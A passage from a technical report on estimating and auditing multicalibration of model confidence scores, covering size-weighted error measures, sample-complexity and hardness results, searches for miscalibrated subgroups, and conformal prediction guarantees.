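where $\mathrm{ECE}_G$ is the expected calibration error (ECE) inside group $G$. Each group's error is multiplied by its share of all answers. If 2% of questions are in Swahili and the ECE there is 0.3, Swahili contributes 0.006. English, with 60% of questions and an ECE of only 0.02, contributes 0.012 and so counts as the worse group.

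Weighting groups by size has a statistical reason, even though it seems backwards for a measure that began as a standard of fairness. Suppose one question in 100,000 is about a certain rare disease, and the model answers all of these with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated everywhere else, its unweighted worst-group error is 0 if it gets 80% of the disease questions right and 0.8 if it gets them all wrong. A random sample of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no disease questions, and so no evidence of which is the case. Because a group can be rarer still, no sample size works for every population. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for weighting groups by size in one of its own measures. The definition that Fedorova and colleagues use has a similar effect, since it allows each group a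 squared calibration error inversely proportional to its share.

Weighting groups by size means that small groups can have large calibration errors even when the multicalibration error is low. A multicalibration error of 0.01 is compatible with an ECE of 0.5 in a group that makes up 2% of answers. Guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.05 in that group would require a multicalibration error below 0.001.

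An evaluator can instead keep the unweighted error and exclude whatever is too rare to measure. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider only groups that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, and only ranges of confidence that contain at least a share $\psi$ of a group's answers. Measuring every remaining gap to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of answers proportional to

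$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi},$$

multiplied by a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. They prove that a random sample cannot be of a smaller order than this. With $\gamma=0.02$, $\psi=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 400,000. The rarest combination of group and confidence range then makes up one answer in a thousand, so it gets about 400 answers.

Rarity matters much less if the evaluator can draw questions from each group directly, as auditors do when they oversample a small language. But the total number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of groups, whereas the same random sample can be used to check all the groups.

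### Positive error for a perfect forecaster

Like estimated ECE, the estimated multicalibration error is almost always above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Nobody can show this directly with real data, because the true probabilities are unknown. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates cases whose true probabilities can be calculated. One simulation uses memos about scientific papers that a journal or conference may accept, and another uses memos about companies that may default on their debts. Known rules determine each outcome from a set of factors, some of which the memo leaves out. Averaging over the possibilities the memo leaves open, weighted by their probabilities, gives the exact chance of acceptance or default.

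A forecaster that states these exact probabilities is calibrated in every group. Dai and colleagues estimated its calibration error from sampled outcomes as the largest size-weighted gap in any combination of group and confidence bin. They used ten bins, with 53 groups of papers and 45 of companies, plus the overall population. In both simulations the estimate shrank as the sample grew but stayed above zero at every sample size they tried. Some of the groups were defined by details that have no bearing on the outcome, such as the month of submission. Each extra group makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance.

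Suppose, for example, that a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with confidence 0.8, and each of 50 groups contains a random half of the questions. The size-weighted gap of one group has a standard error of about 0.009, and the largest of the 50 gaps averages about 0.02. An evaluator who reports 0.02 as the model's multicalibration error has measured only sampling noise.

The estimate can still separate models that differ a lot. In the simulations, a forecaster that always stated the average rate of acceptance or default scored much worse than a regression trained on 1,000 examples.

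To test whether the largest estimated calibration error across groups exceeds what chance would produce, an evaluator can simulate grades from the model's confidences, as T-Cal does for a single population, and recompute the largest error each time. The simulated data keep the real overlaps between groups, so the resulting threshold is usually less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which ignores overlaps. The threshold is only approximate if the model is calibrated in each group but not in their intersections, because the grades are simulated as if the model were calibrated there too.

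### Weighting by noise

Multiplying each group's gap by its share of the answers reduces the noise from small groups more than necessary. The standard error of a gap shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a group with 1% of the answers has a standard error about ten times that of the whole population. Multiplying the group's gap by 0.01 reduces its standard error to about a tenth of the population's, while multiplying by 0.1 would make the two about equal.

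Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, a paper from Meta, use this second kind of weight. Their method sorts the answers in a group by confidence and keeps a running total of grade minus confidence. The difference between the highest and lowest points of this total, divided by the number of answers, is the Kuiper statistic $D_k$ of group $k$. It equals the largest net miscalibration over any range of confidence, so it needs no bins. The measure for the whole family is

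$$M=\max_k\ D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in G_k}C_i(1-C_i)},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated model, again divided by the number of answers, and group 0 is the whole population. If confidences are similar in all groups, the weight $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is roughly the square root of the group's share.

Guy and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted versions of the measure on a survey of 134,094 households in California. A model predicted whether each household owned a tablet computer. They used up to 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten households. Recalibrating the model cut the Kuiper statistic for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, and the weighted measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. But without weights, the worst group's error rose from 0.41 to 0.53, as if recalibration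 had made the model worse. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.2 in each of those worst groups, so each was no more informative than about 20 equally weighted households.

The same numbers show a weakness of the weighted measure. Before recalibration, it exactly equaled the Kuiper statistic of the whole population, so it gave no information about any particular group. Guy and colleagues warn that when overall calibration is poor, the weights tend to hide even severe errors in small groups. A developer using the measure would find those errors only after correcting overall calibration. Reporting each small group's own gap and confidence interval alongside the combined measure is safer for users in those groups.

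### Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data

Producing multicalibrated confidences is a different task from checking the confidences of an existing model. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many graded answers the first task takes. To produce confidences with a multicalibration error of at most $\varepsilon$, a learner needs a number of answers on the order of

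$$\varepsilon^{-3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Average calibration takes only $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because a learner can give every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the difference is between ten thousand and a million, ignoring constants.

The extra factor comes from groups that require fine distinctions. In the hardest cases there are about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of question, and the chance of a correct answer rises in small steps from one kind to the next. With these groups, a multicalibrated model must estimate that chance to within about $\varepsilon$ for nearly every kind. This takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers per kind, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total. The proof needs very few groups, since their number grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

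With a fixed number of groups, the exponent returns to 2. A question can belong to any combination of the groups, so $k$ groups allow at most $2^k$ patterns of membership. A learner can assign each pattern its observed accuracy, which takes about $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ answers. This is practical for three groups, but for 50 the factor $2^k$ is about $10^{15}$.

### Checking a model that already exists

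An evaluator only has to measure the error of the confidences the model gives. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies this for a model with $m$ confidence values and a family of groups with VC dimension $d$. The results cover the ordinary multicalibration error and a stricter version, the swap error, which looks for the worst group separately at each confidence value:

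$$\mathrm{SMC}=\sum_v\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,\mathbf 1\{C=v\}\,(Y-v)\big]\Big|.$$

Suppose a model uses ten equally common confidence values between 0.2 and 0.8, and 20 languages each make up 5% of the answers at every value. At each value, one language is overconfident by 20 points and another is underconfident by 20 points, with a new pair of languages each time. Every language is miscalibrated at only one value, so the ordinary error is $0.1\times0.05\times0.2=0.001$. The swap error sums the largest language error at each of the ten values, which gives 0.01.

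Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Okoroafor's results for measuring either error to within $\varepsilon$ are:

| Error | Answers that are enough | Answers that any method needs | Searches through the family of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | $2^m$ |
| Swap | $md/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt{md}/\varepsilon^2$ | $2m$ |

The second column contains sums and products because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of gaps that chance could inflate. For the ordinary error, each gap is defined by one group and a direction of error, over- or underconfident, at each of the $m$ values. The $2^m$ combinations of directions add $m$ to the logarithm, and the choice of group adds a term proportional to $d$. For the swap error, the group is chosen separately at each value, so the term for the choice of group appears $m$ times.

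Okoroafor proves the lower bounds for tolerances below about 0.0008. There is a wide gap between these bounds and what existing methods achieve, and nobody knows whether a better method could come close to the bounds.

For 50 listed groups, the VC dimension $d$ is at most 5. If the model states confidence in steps of five points, there are $m=21$ possible levels, so $d+m$ is about 26 and $md$ is about 105. At a tolerance of 0.05, checking the ordinary error takes on the order of ten thousand answers, and checking the swap error takes tens of thousands. At a tolerance of 0.01, the ordinary error takes hundreds of thousands of answers, and the swap error takes on the order of a million.

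Most of the answers needed for the ordinary error are needed because of the confidence values. Going from 50 groups to 5,000 raises the bound on $d$ only from 5 to 12. But if the model uses about $1/\varepsilon$ confidence values, the $m/\varepsilon^2$ term alone becomes $1/\varepsilon^3$, which is as many answers as learning takes. These sample sizes are for the size-weighted error, and they are small partly because an error in a small group adds little to that error.

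### Families too large to list

With 50 listed groups, the error is easy to compute from the graded answers because it takes only 1,050 gaps, one for each combination of group and confidence value. Computation becomes the obstacle when there are too many groups to check one by one, such as all those that a small decision tree could define from a question's length, topic and language. Okoroafor therefore assumes a search procedure that takes a positive or negative weight for each answer and finds the group with the largest weighted sum.

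For the swap error, two searches per confidence value are enough, one for each direction of error. The ordinary error requires the same group at every value, so the evaluator must find the best group and the best combination of directions together. Trying every combination takes about two million searches with 21 confidence values and about $10^{30}$ with 101 values, one for each whole percentage.

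Okoroafor proves that computing the ordinary multicalibration error is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a confidence value, and its side of the division becomes the direction of error at that value. The group with the largest error then collects the links between the two sides, so a fast method for computing the multicalibration error would also solve the network problem. Even approximating the error to within some constant factor is NP-hard.

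Fewer than $4m$ well-chosen combinations of directions still give a rough estimate, which is at most a factor of $\sqrt m$ too low, apart from sampling error. With $m = 21$ values, this takes fewer than 84 searches, and the factor is about 4.6. If the estimate is 0.01, the true error is at most about 0.046, plus an allowance for sampling error. An evaluator could use this to certify a model with a very small error, but a larger estimate would leave the true value unclear.

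For some families of groups, learning a multicalibrated model is therefore computationally easier than computing the error of a model someone else trained. A learner can adjust its own model to pass the rough tests by a wide margin, but an evaluator cannot change the model it measures.

### Three questions and two groups

Another way to measure multicalibration is to ask how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become calibrated in every group. This extends the distance to calibration from one population to many groups:

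$$\mathrm{dMC}(C)=\min_{C'\ \text{multicalibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)-C'(X)|.$$

Derhake and colleagues show with a very small example that no finite sample can measure this distance. There are three equally common questions, and the model gives each a confidence of 0.5:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a correct answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | $0.8+\alpha$ |
| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
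| In group A | yes | yes | no |
| In group B | no | yes | yes |

If $\alpha=0$, the average chance is 0.5 in both groups. The model is calibrated in each of them, so its distance to multicalibration is 0.

Now let $\alpha=0.01$. Group B's average chance rises to 0.505, and the model is no longer calibrated there. To be calibrated in group A, the model must either give both questions a confidence of 0.5 or give their true chances, 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, it must either give both questions 0.505 or give their true chances, 0.2 and 0.81. Question 2 belongs to both groups but can have only one confidence, so it must be 0.2, the only value that works in both. The other two confidences must then be 0.8 and 0.81.

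The nearest multicalibrated model is therefore the one that gives the true chance for every question. Moving there changes the confidences by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.31, or about 0.303 on average. For any positive $\alpha$ up to 0.2, the same argument gives

$$\mathrm{dMC}=\frac{0.3+0.3+(0.3+\alpha)}{3}=0.3+\frac{\alpha}{3}.$$

The distance to multicalibration jumps from 0 to more than 0.3 as soon as $\alpha$ is positive. To detect the jump, an evaluator would have to determine whether a success rate is exactly 0.8 or very slightly higher. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this takes about 38,000 answers for $\alpha=0.01$ and 3.8 million for $\alpha=0.001$. For any sample size $n$ fixed in advance, changing $\alpha$ from 0 to $0.03/n$ changes the probability of any verdict by at most one percentage point, so no test can reliably detect the jump, and the distance is not testable.

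Repeated questions solved the problem of two worlds with the same grades, but they do not help here. This example has only three questions, and each appears thousands of times in a large sample, so the evaluator can estimate all three chances very accurately. But the distance depends on whether two of them are exactly equal.

The multicalibration error of the same model is only $\alpha/3$, because group B makes up two-thirds of the population and has a gap of $\alpha/2$. An evaluator can measure this error easily, and it shows that accuracy nearly equals confidence for people in both groups. The distance is large because no small repair makes calibration perfect in both groups. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the multicalibration error is more useful than the distance.

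Derhake and colleagues construct similar examples for populations with any number of questions, each with a jump of at least 0.2. In these examples, the family of groups also includes the whole population and the complement of every group in the family.

### Checking the intersections

The jump disappears if the model must also be calibrated on the questions that the two groups share. In the example, they share only question 2, so the model's confidence on it must be 0.2 for every $\alpha$. Its other confidences must then equal the true chances, and the distance is $0.3+\alpha/3$, including at $\alpha=0$.

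Derhake and colleagues prove that this repair works for any family of groups that covers the population. Requiring calibration on all intersections is equivalent to requiring it in every cell, where a cell contains all the questions that belong to exactly the same groups. The new distance is the average of the cells' ordinary distances to calibration, weighted by cell size. It changes by no more than the average change in the true chances, and it equals the original distance except in isolated cases such as $\alpha=0$.

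A model can also be calibrated on every group and still mislead users whose questions fall in the intersection of two groups. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of medical questions in Portuguese, medical questions in English, non-medical questions in Portuguese and non-medical questions in English, all with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is 50% on medical questions in Portuguese and on non-medical questions in English, and 90% on the other two combinations. Accuracy is then 70% on each of the four groups (Portuguese, English, medical and non-medical), so the multicalibration error for these groups is 0. But a nurse who asks medical questions in Portuguese can expect half of the model's answers to be wrong, rather than the 30% its confidence implies.

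Checking every intersection can require an enormous sample. Derhake and colleagues describe a family of $k$ groups with $2^{k-1}$ equally common cells and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5. In one case, the model has an even chance of being right in every cell, and the distance is 0. In the other, it is always right in half of the cells and always wrong in the rest, and the distance is 0.5. An evaluator can hardly tell these cases apart until two graded answers fall in the same cell, which takes about $2^{k/2}$ answers. For 50 groups, that is tens of millions.

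Real families of groups usually have fewer cells, because many groups exclude each other. If each question has one language, one topic and one type of user, then 50 groups consisting of 20 languages, 25 topics and 5 types of user have at most 2,500 combinations. Checking every cell for an overall gap of five points would still take 1.25 million answers, at 500 per cell. The evaluator would also have to find enough questions for combinations that users rarely ask about.

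Derhake and colleagues give a method that works with a finite sample when there are only a few cells, all of reasonable size, but its guarantee is loose. As in a single population, graded answers give only a range for the distance. With three cells, an estimate of 0.001 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.22 plus an allowance for sampling error. For most audits, it is more informative to add the important intersections to the list of named groups and report the signed gap in each.

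## Can an audit find miscalibrated groups that nobody named in advance?

An audit can find miscalibrated groups that nobody named, but it can't show that none remain. The auditor trains a second model to predict which answers are wrong, then checks on fresh answers whether the second model's predictions are better than the first model's confidence. If they are, the confidence is miscalibrated somewhere, and the second model shows where to look. If they aren't, the confidence may be right, or the second model may have lacked the features, the data or the computing time to find the error.

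### Predicting the model's mistakes

Suppose a rule $h$ predicts each answer's chance of being correct from its recorded features $X$, and let $\pi(X)=P(Y=1\mid X)$ be the true chance. The rule's advantage over the confidence, measured by the Brier score, is

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-C)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-h(X))^2=\mathbb{E}(\pi(X)-C)^2-\mathbb{E}(\pi(X)-h(X))^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}(\pi(X)-C)^2.$$

The noise in the grades adds the same amount to both Brier scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An auditor can estimate this difference from graded answers, and the average squared error of the confidence, measured against the true probability of a correct answer, is at least as large. If a rule beats the confidence by 0.02, that squared error is at least 0.02, which means a root-mean-square error of at least 14 percentage points.

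The advantage never gives an upper limit on the true error, because it is smaller than the true error by $\mathbb{E}(\pi(X)-h(X))^2$, the rule's own error, which is unknown. In world B, where the model always fails on a random 30% of questions, a rule that can't tell those questions from the rest can do no better than predicting 0.7 for every question. The audit then detects no error, although the average squared error is 0.21. The choice of features also matters, since a rule that uses only the length of a question will miss errors that depend on its topic.

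Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use this idea to check prediction sets. They compare the rule with the target coverage, such as 90%, instead of with a confidence. The target may differ from case to case, so the method carries over to confidence. For most purposes they recommend a version based on absolute errors, which for confidence becomes

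$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(h(X)-C)\,(Y-C)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,|\pi(X)-C|,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Here the rule only has to predict whether the confidence is too low or too high. It thereby divides the answers into two groups, and the measure adds up their calibration gaps, weighted by size, with the sign reversed where the rule predicts overconfidence. In the minutes-and-hours example, a rule that recognizes time conversions gives $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$, the true average error. A rule based on a feature unrelated to time conversions gives zero.

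If the auditor fixes the rule before testing it, the number of test answers needed doesn't depend on how many rules the auditor tried. At a confidence of 0.8, about 400 fresh answers give an 80% chance of detecting a value of 0.05, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Training the rule requires additional answers.

### Searching and testing on the same answers

An auditor who picks the topic with the most mistakes can find apparent overconfidence in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions on each of 200 topics, always with confidence 0.8. On average, its accuracy on that topic will be about 68%. A result this low would have a probability of only about 0.3% for a topic chosen in advance, but it is typical for the worst of 200 topics. On new questions about the same topic, the expected accuracy is 80%.

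Worst-slab coverage, a common check on prediction sets, can make coverage look too low when the auditor searches and tests on the same data. A slab is the set of cases for which a given weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. The auditor tries many slabs, each with at least a tenth of the data, and reports the lowest coverage found. Even if true coverage is 90% everywhere, the lowest observed coverage is below 90% on average, and Braun and colleagues show that the shortfall grows with the number of features.

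Cross-validation tests each rule on cases that weren't used to train it, without setting half the data aside. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues, the auditor splits the graded cases into five equal parts, trains a rule on four and computes the measure on the fifth. The auditor repeats this until each part has served once as the test, then averages the five results. Because the five rules share training data, a single split is safer when the auditor needs a test with a known false-alarm rate.

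Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated cases with eight features, only one of which affected how widely the outcome varied. Intervals of constant width covered 90% of outcomes on average, but too many in some places and too few in others. Ideal intervals, computed from the true distribution, covered 90% everywhere. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Measure | Value for perfect coverage | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
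|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error found by a learned rule | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average coverage gap by cluster | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any slab | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |

The true average error of the constant-width intervals was 0.098, so the learned rule detected nearly all of it. Measuring the coverage gap within clusters of cases that were similar across all eight features hardly distinguished the constant-width intervals from the ideal ones. Most clusters mixed cases with too much coverage and cases with too little, so the errors canceled. Slab search reported a serious failure even for the ideal intervals, and it still overstated the problem when run on 50,000 cases.

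The learned rule's value for the ideal intervals is slightly negative. This is typical of rules that have learned only noise, because they tend to do no better than the target on new cases. Such rules therefore don't create false violations on average, but a single result still needs a confidence interval.

The choice of search method can greatly change the result. On eight real datasets, boosted decision trees recovered on average 69% of the largest absolute error that any method found, while clustering recovered only 34%. For squared errors, the shares were 46% and 10%. An auditor who used clustering could therefore conclude that a model was nearly calibrated when a better search of the same answers would show that it wasn't. These experiments used tables of numbers and categories. For text, Braun and colleagues suggest either a strong text classifier or a tabular one applied to embeddings,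 the numbers a language model uses to represent text.

### Which answers count as similar

The auditor can also test a whole family of rules without training any of them. The kernel test that Dey and colleagues include in RADAR starts from a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, and computes

$$\mathrm{SKCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-C)\,(Y'-C')\,k(X,X')\big]$$

for pairs of independent answers. The result, the squared kernel calibration error, is positive when similar answers tend to be wrong in the same direction. It is also the square of the largest average of $(Y-C)f(X)$ over a family of functions $f$ that the kernel defines, so this one number summarizes a search through the whole family.

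The test uses only pairs of answers to different questions. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor subtracts the average error over all questions from each error, then multiplies all of a question's errors by the same random number, positive or negative. Recomputing the statistic many times with new random numbers shows how large it gets when errors have no consistent direction. The test raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

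Dey and colleagues measured the test's power on simulated answers with confidence 0.35 or 0.65. Accuracy was five points above the confidence in one half of the questions and five points below it in the other half, so average calibration was perfect. They ran each test 2,000 times, and it raised an alarm in the following shares of runs:

| Number of questions | Confidence only | Confidence and subgroup | Subgroup difference only | Learned rule |
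|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 19% | 15% |
| 500 | 5% | 44% | 65% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 98% | 100% | 89% |

These errors cancel, so the confidence-only test can't detect them, and its alarms are all due to chance. An auditor who names the right group in advance can use the test of the subgroup difference, which needs fewer questions than the more general test but looks for only one pattern. The learned rule used 500 additional graded answers for training. With 2,000 test questions it still missed the error 11% of the time, probably because 500 answers were sometimes too few to learn the right pattern. Every test except the confidence-only one received the subgroup label, which an auditor of a real chatbot may not have.

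When the confidence was calibrated, the test using confidence and subgroup raised false alarms in 4.9% to 5.9% of runs across seven settings, some with up to 16 answers per question. The theory guarantees a 5% rate only for large samples. In one later simulation with 100 questions, the rate was 7.25%, but an exact test on the same data gave 6.6%, so much of the excess was luck. For small audits, Dey and colleagues consider exact tests, or tests that randomly flip the signs of the errors, safer where their assumptions hold.

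A model's confidence can be far from correct even when the kernel statistic is small. Suppose a model is always right on one kind of question and always wrong on another, equally common kind, and gives confidence 0.5 to both. If the kernel assigns similarity $\rho$ to questions of different kinds and 1 to questions of the same kind, the statistic is $(1-\rho)/8$. At $\rho=0.99$ this is only 0.00125, although every confidence is wrong by 0.5. Dey and colleagues derive an upper limit on the statistic that is valid in finite samples. With 2,000 questions, this limit can't fall below about 0.006, so it can't rule out this model.

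### Groups that audits have found

Dey and colleagues also used decision trees to search real language model answers for miscalibrated groups. They grew each tree on one set of questions, tested its groups on a second set, and evaluated corrections on a third. Seven of the 300 searches found a group that was miscalibrated according to a test valid in finite samples. All seven groups depended on answer length.

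In one case, the audit found a group of 510 evaluation answers that had an average confidence of 0.92, but only 1.2% of them were right. The researchers inspected 20 of the long answers, and all had reached the 1,024-token limit before giving a final answer. Nobody had named this group in advance, but once the audit had found it, a length check could identify its members without grading. On a different confidence score, 1,440 searches found nothing, but each used only 75 to 100 test questions, so this is weak evidence that no miscalibrated groups exist.

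Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, estimate how the calibration gap varies from question to question, which they call a miscalibration field. Their method trains a small neural network $\phi$ to place questions with similar errors close together. The estimated gap for a new question $x$ is then a weighted average of the errors on nearby training questions:

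$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))\,(Y_i-C_i)}{\sum_i K(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))},$$

where the weight $K$ falls with distance. Training makes the average of $\hat\delta^2$ as large as possible, so that errors in opposite directions end up in different places instead of canceling. Left unchecked, the network could isolate each training question and simply reproduce its error, noise included. A penalty therefore discourages neighborhoods with too few questions.

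They applied the method to twelve language models (their appendix lists only ten) on three multiple-choice benchmarks and one dataset of human preferences between two chatbot responses. For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, they trained the network on 80% of the data, chose settings on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. The network's input was the language model's internal representation of the question. They compared calibration on the whole test set with calibration in the regions where the field predicted over- or underconfidence of more than five points.

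In 18 combinations, the worse region's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. In other combinations, the model was overconfident to a similar degree throughout. The trained network found a worse-than-average region in 80% of combinations. Averaging over neighbors in the language model's original representation, without training $\phi$, found one in 58%.

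To check how much of this the search could produce by itself, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels and reran the whole procedure for six combinations. The excess error in the worse region was always larger with the real labels. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, it was 0.135, against an average of 0.063 with shuffled labels. But shuffled labels are not a pure noise baseline. A shuffled label minus the confidence still tends to be lower when the confidence is high, so the search can learn to sort questions by confidence. This might explain much of the 0.063, but is unlikely to explain an excess twice as large. A cleaner baseline would simulate the labels from the confidences, as T-Cal does.

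An auditor may find it hard to act on these regions. A region in a neural network's representation has no name, unlike "answers of exactly 1,024 tokens", and its boundary depends partly on the random seed used in training. For Ministral-3-14B on the preference data, fields trained with different seeds agreed on the direction of the error for 79% of test examples. The network is also not guaranteed to find the true pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove only that averaging over more neighbors reduces noise once $\phi$ is fixed.

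### Bounds for every group in a family

The auditor does not need to split the data if the bounds hold for every group in a stated family at once. The auditor can then pick the most worrying group after seeing all the results and still rely on its bound. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) constructs such bounds for almost any measure of performance, including the calibration gap $Y-C$.

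Their method uses the bootstrap. In each resampled version of the test set, it records the largest difference between a group's new gap and its original one, after adjusting for group size. The value that this largest difference stays below in 95% of the samples is $t$. For a group with observed gap $\hat g_G$ and share $q_G$ of the answers, the lower limit on the true gap is

$$\hat g_G-t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{q_G}},$$

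where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual errors. An upper limit works the same way. The formula applies only above a minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set at 1%. Below it the margin grows much faster, so a group of half the minimum size has a margin four times as wide as one at the minimum.

Cherian and Candès illustrate the method with 90% prediction intervals for a quantity that depends on one feature, which runs from 0 to 5. Using 4,000 cases, they computed bounds for 1,275 ranges of the feature. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and no range of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%. Unlike a learned rule, these bounds give a maximum size for any violation, but only within the stated family of ranges.

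The guarantee holds for any family of groups with finite VC dimension, even an infinite one, but only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold for all groups at once 90% of the time did so in 81% of runs with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600.

Bounds that hold for every group at once are also wider. For 200 separate topics, they extend about 3.7 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for one topic chosen in advance. If the auditor instead uses half the data to find a suspicious topic and the other half to test it, the margin is about 2.8 times the full-data standard error. Splitting is therefore more precise for a single suspicious topic, as long as half the data is enough to find it.

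Auditors who only want a list of groups to investigate can accept a weaker guarantee that, on average, at most 10% of the flagged groups are false alarms. Cherian and Candès used this guarantee to audit COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labeled high-risk. The new audit tested groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false-positive rate at least five percentage points above average. When there are infinitely many possible groups, Cherian and Candès recommend using part of the data to find a short list, for example with a regression tree, and the rest to test the groups on it.

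### Families too rich to search

The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of features. If each question has 20 yes-or-no features, and a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, there are about 3.5 billion groups. With 40 features there are about $10^{19}$. The main obstacle is finding the worst group, rather than collecting enough graded answers. If the groups are large, going from 200 groups to 3.5 billion widens a Bonferroni-corrected margin only from 3.7 to about 6.8 standard errors.

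Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that searching a family of groups for violations of equal rates of positive decisions, or of equal false-positive rates, is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning of that family. Agnostic learning means finding a rule in a given family that predicts labels almost as well as the family's best rule, even if no rule fits perfectly. Weak agnostic learning requires only a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in the family clearly does.

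A short calculation shows why the same difficulty arises for calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer confidence 0.5 and is right half the time. For any group $G$, consider the rule that predicts "correct" inside $G$ and "incorrect" outside it. The rule's accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,(Y-\tfrac12)\big],$$

which is one half plus twice the group's size-weighted calibration gap. The group with the largest positive gap therefore gives the most accurate rule, and a fast method for finding it would also solve agnostic learning. The NP-hardness of the ordinary multicalibration error came from combining many confidence values, but here a single value is enough. Even for groups that only combine required features, such as "medical, in Swahili and short", it is NP-hard to find a rule of this kind that beats chance, even when one of them is almost perfectly accurate.

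These results concern the worst case, and many real failures are easier to find. A decision tree found the cut-off answers from their length alone. But some patterns are simple to describe and practically impossible to find. Suppose each question has 100 independent yes-or-no features, with both values equally likely. The model always gives confidence 0.5. It is right 90% of the time when the number of "yes" values among a secret set of 50 features is odd, and 10% of the time when it is even. In any group defined without using all 50, the model is right exactly 50% of the time, so it appears perfectly calibrated.

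About 500 graded answers contain enough information to identify the secret set, because the correct set matches about 90% of the grades and every other set almost certainly matches fewer than 80%. But there are about $10^{30}$ sets to try, and finding a shortcut means solving learning parity with noise, a problem whose difficulty some cryptographic schemes rely on. An audit with decision trees, kernels or neural networks would almost certainly find nothing, even though the confidence is wrong by 40 points on every question.

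## Can a guarantee for each group be built in rather than tested afterwards?

A guarantee can be built in for groups listed in advance, if the developer has graded answers from each. The developer can choose a cutoff or recalibrate confidence so that each group provably gets its target coverage or has limited calibration error. But the proofs depend on assumptions about the questions, the grades and the groups, and some guarantees hold only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected.

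### One cutoff for each group

Split conformal prediction is the simplest procedure of this kind. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and gives each option a score, with lower scores for options that seem more plausible. The developer collects 100 graded questions, called the calibration set, and notes the score of the right option in each. The 91st smallest of these 100 scores becomes the cutoff. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option that scores at or below the cutoff.

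If the new question comes from the same population, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking of old and new scores together. For the lowest 91 places, the score is at or below the cutoff. The prediction set therefore contains the right option with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. In general, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

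This works for a bad model too, but its prediction sets are larger.

The developer can guarantee coverage in each of 20 languages by running the procedure separately on each language's questions. The proof then applies to each language. At a 90% target, nine calibration questions per language are enough for a finite cutoff.

### Coverage after the calibration set is drawn

The 90.1% averages over the questions users might ask and also over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A deployed system has only one calibration set, and its users get whatever coverage the resulting cutoff provides. This realized coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$ if no scores are tied. For 100 calibration questions and a 90% target, its standard deviation is

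$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{91\times 10}{101^2\times 102}}\approx 0.030,$$

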